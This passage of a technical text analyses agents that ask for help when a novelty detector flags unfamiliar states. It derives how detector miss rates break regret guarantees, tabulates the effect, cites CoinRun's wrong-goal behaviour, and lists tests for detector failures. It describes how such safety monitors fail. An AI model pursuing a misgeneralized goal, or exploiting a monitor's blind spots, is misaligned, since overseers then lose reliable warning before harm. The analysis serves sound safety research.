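Now suppose that when a wrong proposal has no example within ε, the detector still calls the state familiar with probability δ. The agent then takes the wrong action instead of asking, which can reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe by as much as 1. This gives

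total regret ≤ LεR + δR.

With the theorem's settings, R grows roughly like T^(1/(2n+2)) × d log T. The first term still goes to zero, but the second grows with R, so the bound is no longer subconstant for any fixed δ above zero. The reward guarantee also fails, because it multiplies this total by T + 1.

The next table applies the formula to the earlier one-dimensional example, with the same constants.

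| | T = 10^4 | T = 10^8 | T = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals, at most | 69 | 1,382 | 20,723 |
| Regret bound with exact distances | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Added to the bound if δ = 1% | 0.69 | 13.8 | 207 |
| Added to the bound if δ = 0.1% | 0.07 | 1.4 | 21 |
| Largest δ that adds at most 0.01 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 138,000 | 1 in 2.1 million |

A bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The agent may do better than these limits, for example if most wrong actions are harmless, but then the designer is relying on luck or a further assumption.

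Detection errors do much less damage when their size is bounded. If the detector never underestimates a distance by more than a factor of 2, the agent accepts examples up to 2ε away, and the regret bound only doubles and still goes to zero. The guarantee can therefore hold when the detector is always somewhat inaccurate, but not when it is nearly always exact and occasionally misses completely.

False alarms increase the number of queries. If the detector calls a familiar state unfamiliar with probability 1 percent, the agent will keep asking for help on at least about 1 percent of steps, however long it runs. A guarantee that both regret and the share of steps with queries vanish requires a detector whose false alarms and missed detections both become rarer as the run gets longer.

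The relevant δ is the miss rate among unfamiliar states where the learner's proposal is wrong, which may be far higher than the average miss rate on a benchmark. In CoinRun, the agent ran past the coin because its features apparently left the coin out, so any signal computed from those features missed it too. Adding a second detector with a miss rate of 0.1 percent would reduce a δ of 0.1 percent to one in a million if the two detectors' misses were independent. If both detectors rely on the same features, the second may not reduce δ at all.

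Very small miss rates are also hard to confirm. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a miss rate is no higher than 1 in 6,900 takes about 21,000 independent cases without a miss, and each case must be an unfamiliar state in which the learner is wrong.

### A checklist of tests

| Test | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare the return curve with one random toss per episode | The signal carries no useful information |
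| Compare it with a random toss at every step, or with a timer | The signal only measures how long the agent has been stuck |
| Apply a threshold from training to the changed environment, and see whether requests become more frequent | The signal doesn't register the change |
| Record whether the agent asks before or after its first serious error | The agent asks too late |
| Add or remove one decisive feature, such as the coin, a vase or the word "not" | The agent asks for reasons unrelated to the danger |
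| Train a simple classifier to find that feature in the agent's internal representation | The representation has lost the feature, so no threshold can help |
| Change irrelevant details, such as the lighting or the wording | The agent wastes queries on harmless novelty |
| Make the wrong goal fatal instead of harmless | The signal works only when the agent can afford to fail first |
| Fix the threshold before collecting any unfamiliar test cases | The results depend on tuning to the test |
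| Measure misses only where the learner's proposal is wrong | The learner and the detector share a blind spot |
| Compare a quitting prompt with a general safety prompt, and with random quitting | The improvement doesn't come from recognizing risky situations |
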